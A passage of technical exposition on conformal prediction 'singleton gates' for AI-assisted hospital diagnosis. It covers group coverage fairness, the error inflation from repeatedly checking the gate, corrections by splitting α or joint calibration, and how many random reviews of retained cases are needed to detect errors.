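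Equal coverage across groups can also harm the people it is meant to help. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) cites randomised trials by Cresswell and colleagues in which people made decisions using prediction sets, and equalising coverage led to unequal results between groups. One proposed alternative is to equalise set size. With a singleton gate, larger sets for one group mean more escalations and longer waits for that group, while equal set sizes may leave that group with more errors. A hospital should therefore compare the escalation rate and the error rate among retained cases across groups.

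### Checking the gate repeatedly

Some systems apply the gate several times, for example after each round of a debate or whenever a new test result arrives, and stop at the first singleton. Stopping this way loses the standard guarantee, as the section on panels explained. Suppose a patient's set holds two diagnoses, including the right one, after the first, third and fourth checks, but only a wrong diagnosis after the second. A system that stops at the first singleton accepts the wrong diagnosis, while one that looks only at the fourth set escalates the case.

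The harm from repeated checks depends on how much their misses overlap. If every check misses the true diagnosis for the same patients, repetition adds no errors. The miss rates add up only in the worst case, where each check misses the diagnosis for different patients.

Results from Wang and colleagues fit this concern. On 4,339 logic questions, their panel's singletons were right 91.0% of the time when they first appeared in the first round, 89.1% in the second, and only about 81% in the last two. Part of the decline must be because the questions still open after two rounds are harder.

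The simplest correction is to divide α among the checks, so four checks at 0.0125 each keep the total within 0.05. Alternatively, the hospital can run all four checks on every calibration case, record the true diagnosis's worst score in each case, and calculate one cut-off from those scores. A new patient's true diagnosis then stays in all four sets with 95% probability, so the system can stop after any check.

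Both corrections enlarge the sets and escalate more cases. They also require the hospital to choose the number of checks in advance, which is hard on a ward where results arrive at unpredictable times. Wang and colleagues mention joint calibration and sequential methods, which would allow stopping at any time, as possible solutions.

### Reviewing a sample of retained cases

In random review, a clinician checks a random sample of retained cases and records how many of the accepted diagnoses are wrong. This can find any kind of confident error, including kinds that nobody anticipated. But errors among retained cases should be rare, so a small sample contains few or none.

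| True error rate among retained cases | 50 reviews | 300 reviews | 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2 errors expected, 13% chance of finding none | 12, under 0.1% | 40, under 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.5, 61% | 3, 5% | 10, under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.05, 95% | 0.3, 74% | 1, 37% |

Finding no errors in 50 reviewed cases is weak reassurance, because the true error rate could still be almost 6% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). If the gate misses a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 cases it does not escalate, the hospital would need to review about 3,000 of those cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one such error.

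Detecting a rise in the error rate also takes many reviews. If the rate doubles from 2% to 4%, a sample of 100 would contain about four errors instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hospital needs about 390 reviews for an 80% chance of detecting the change. In the queue example from the previous section, reviewing 5% of retained cases gives about 1.1 reviews an hour. At that rate, 390 reviews take about two weeks even if cases arrive day and night, and 3,000 take nearly four months.

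Lundström and Lindvall suggest that reviewers can also choose more cases of the types most likely to contain errors. For example, a hospital might review every retained chest-pain case and 2% of the other retained cases. This finds more errors for the same amount of work, but the hospital has to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate, and it chooses the types based on the errors it already expects.

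Reviewers should form their own opinion before they see the accepted diagnosis, because AI advice can sway them. Even then, a reviewer who has only the original record can't see what it leaves out. For patient A, the review would probably confirm appendicitis. The hospital would discover the ectopic pregnancy only by checking what happened to her afterwards, through the operation report, later test results or a return visit.
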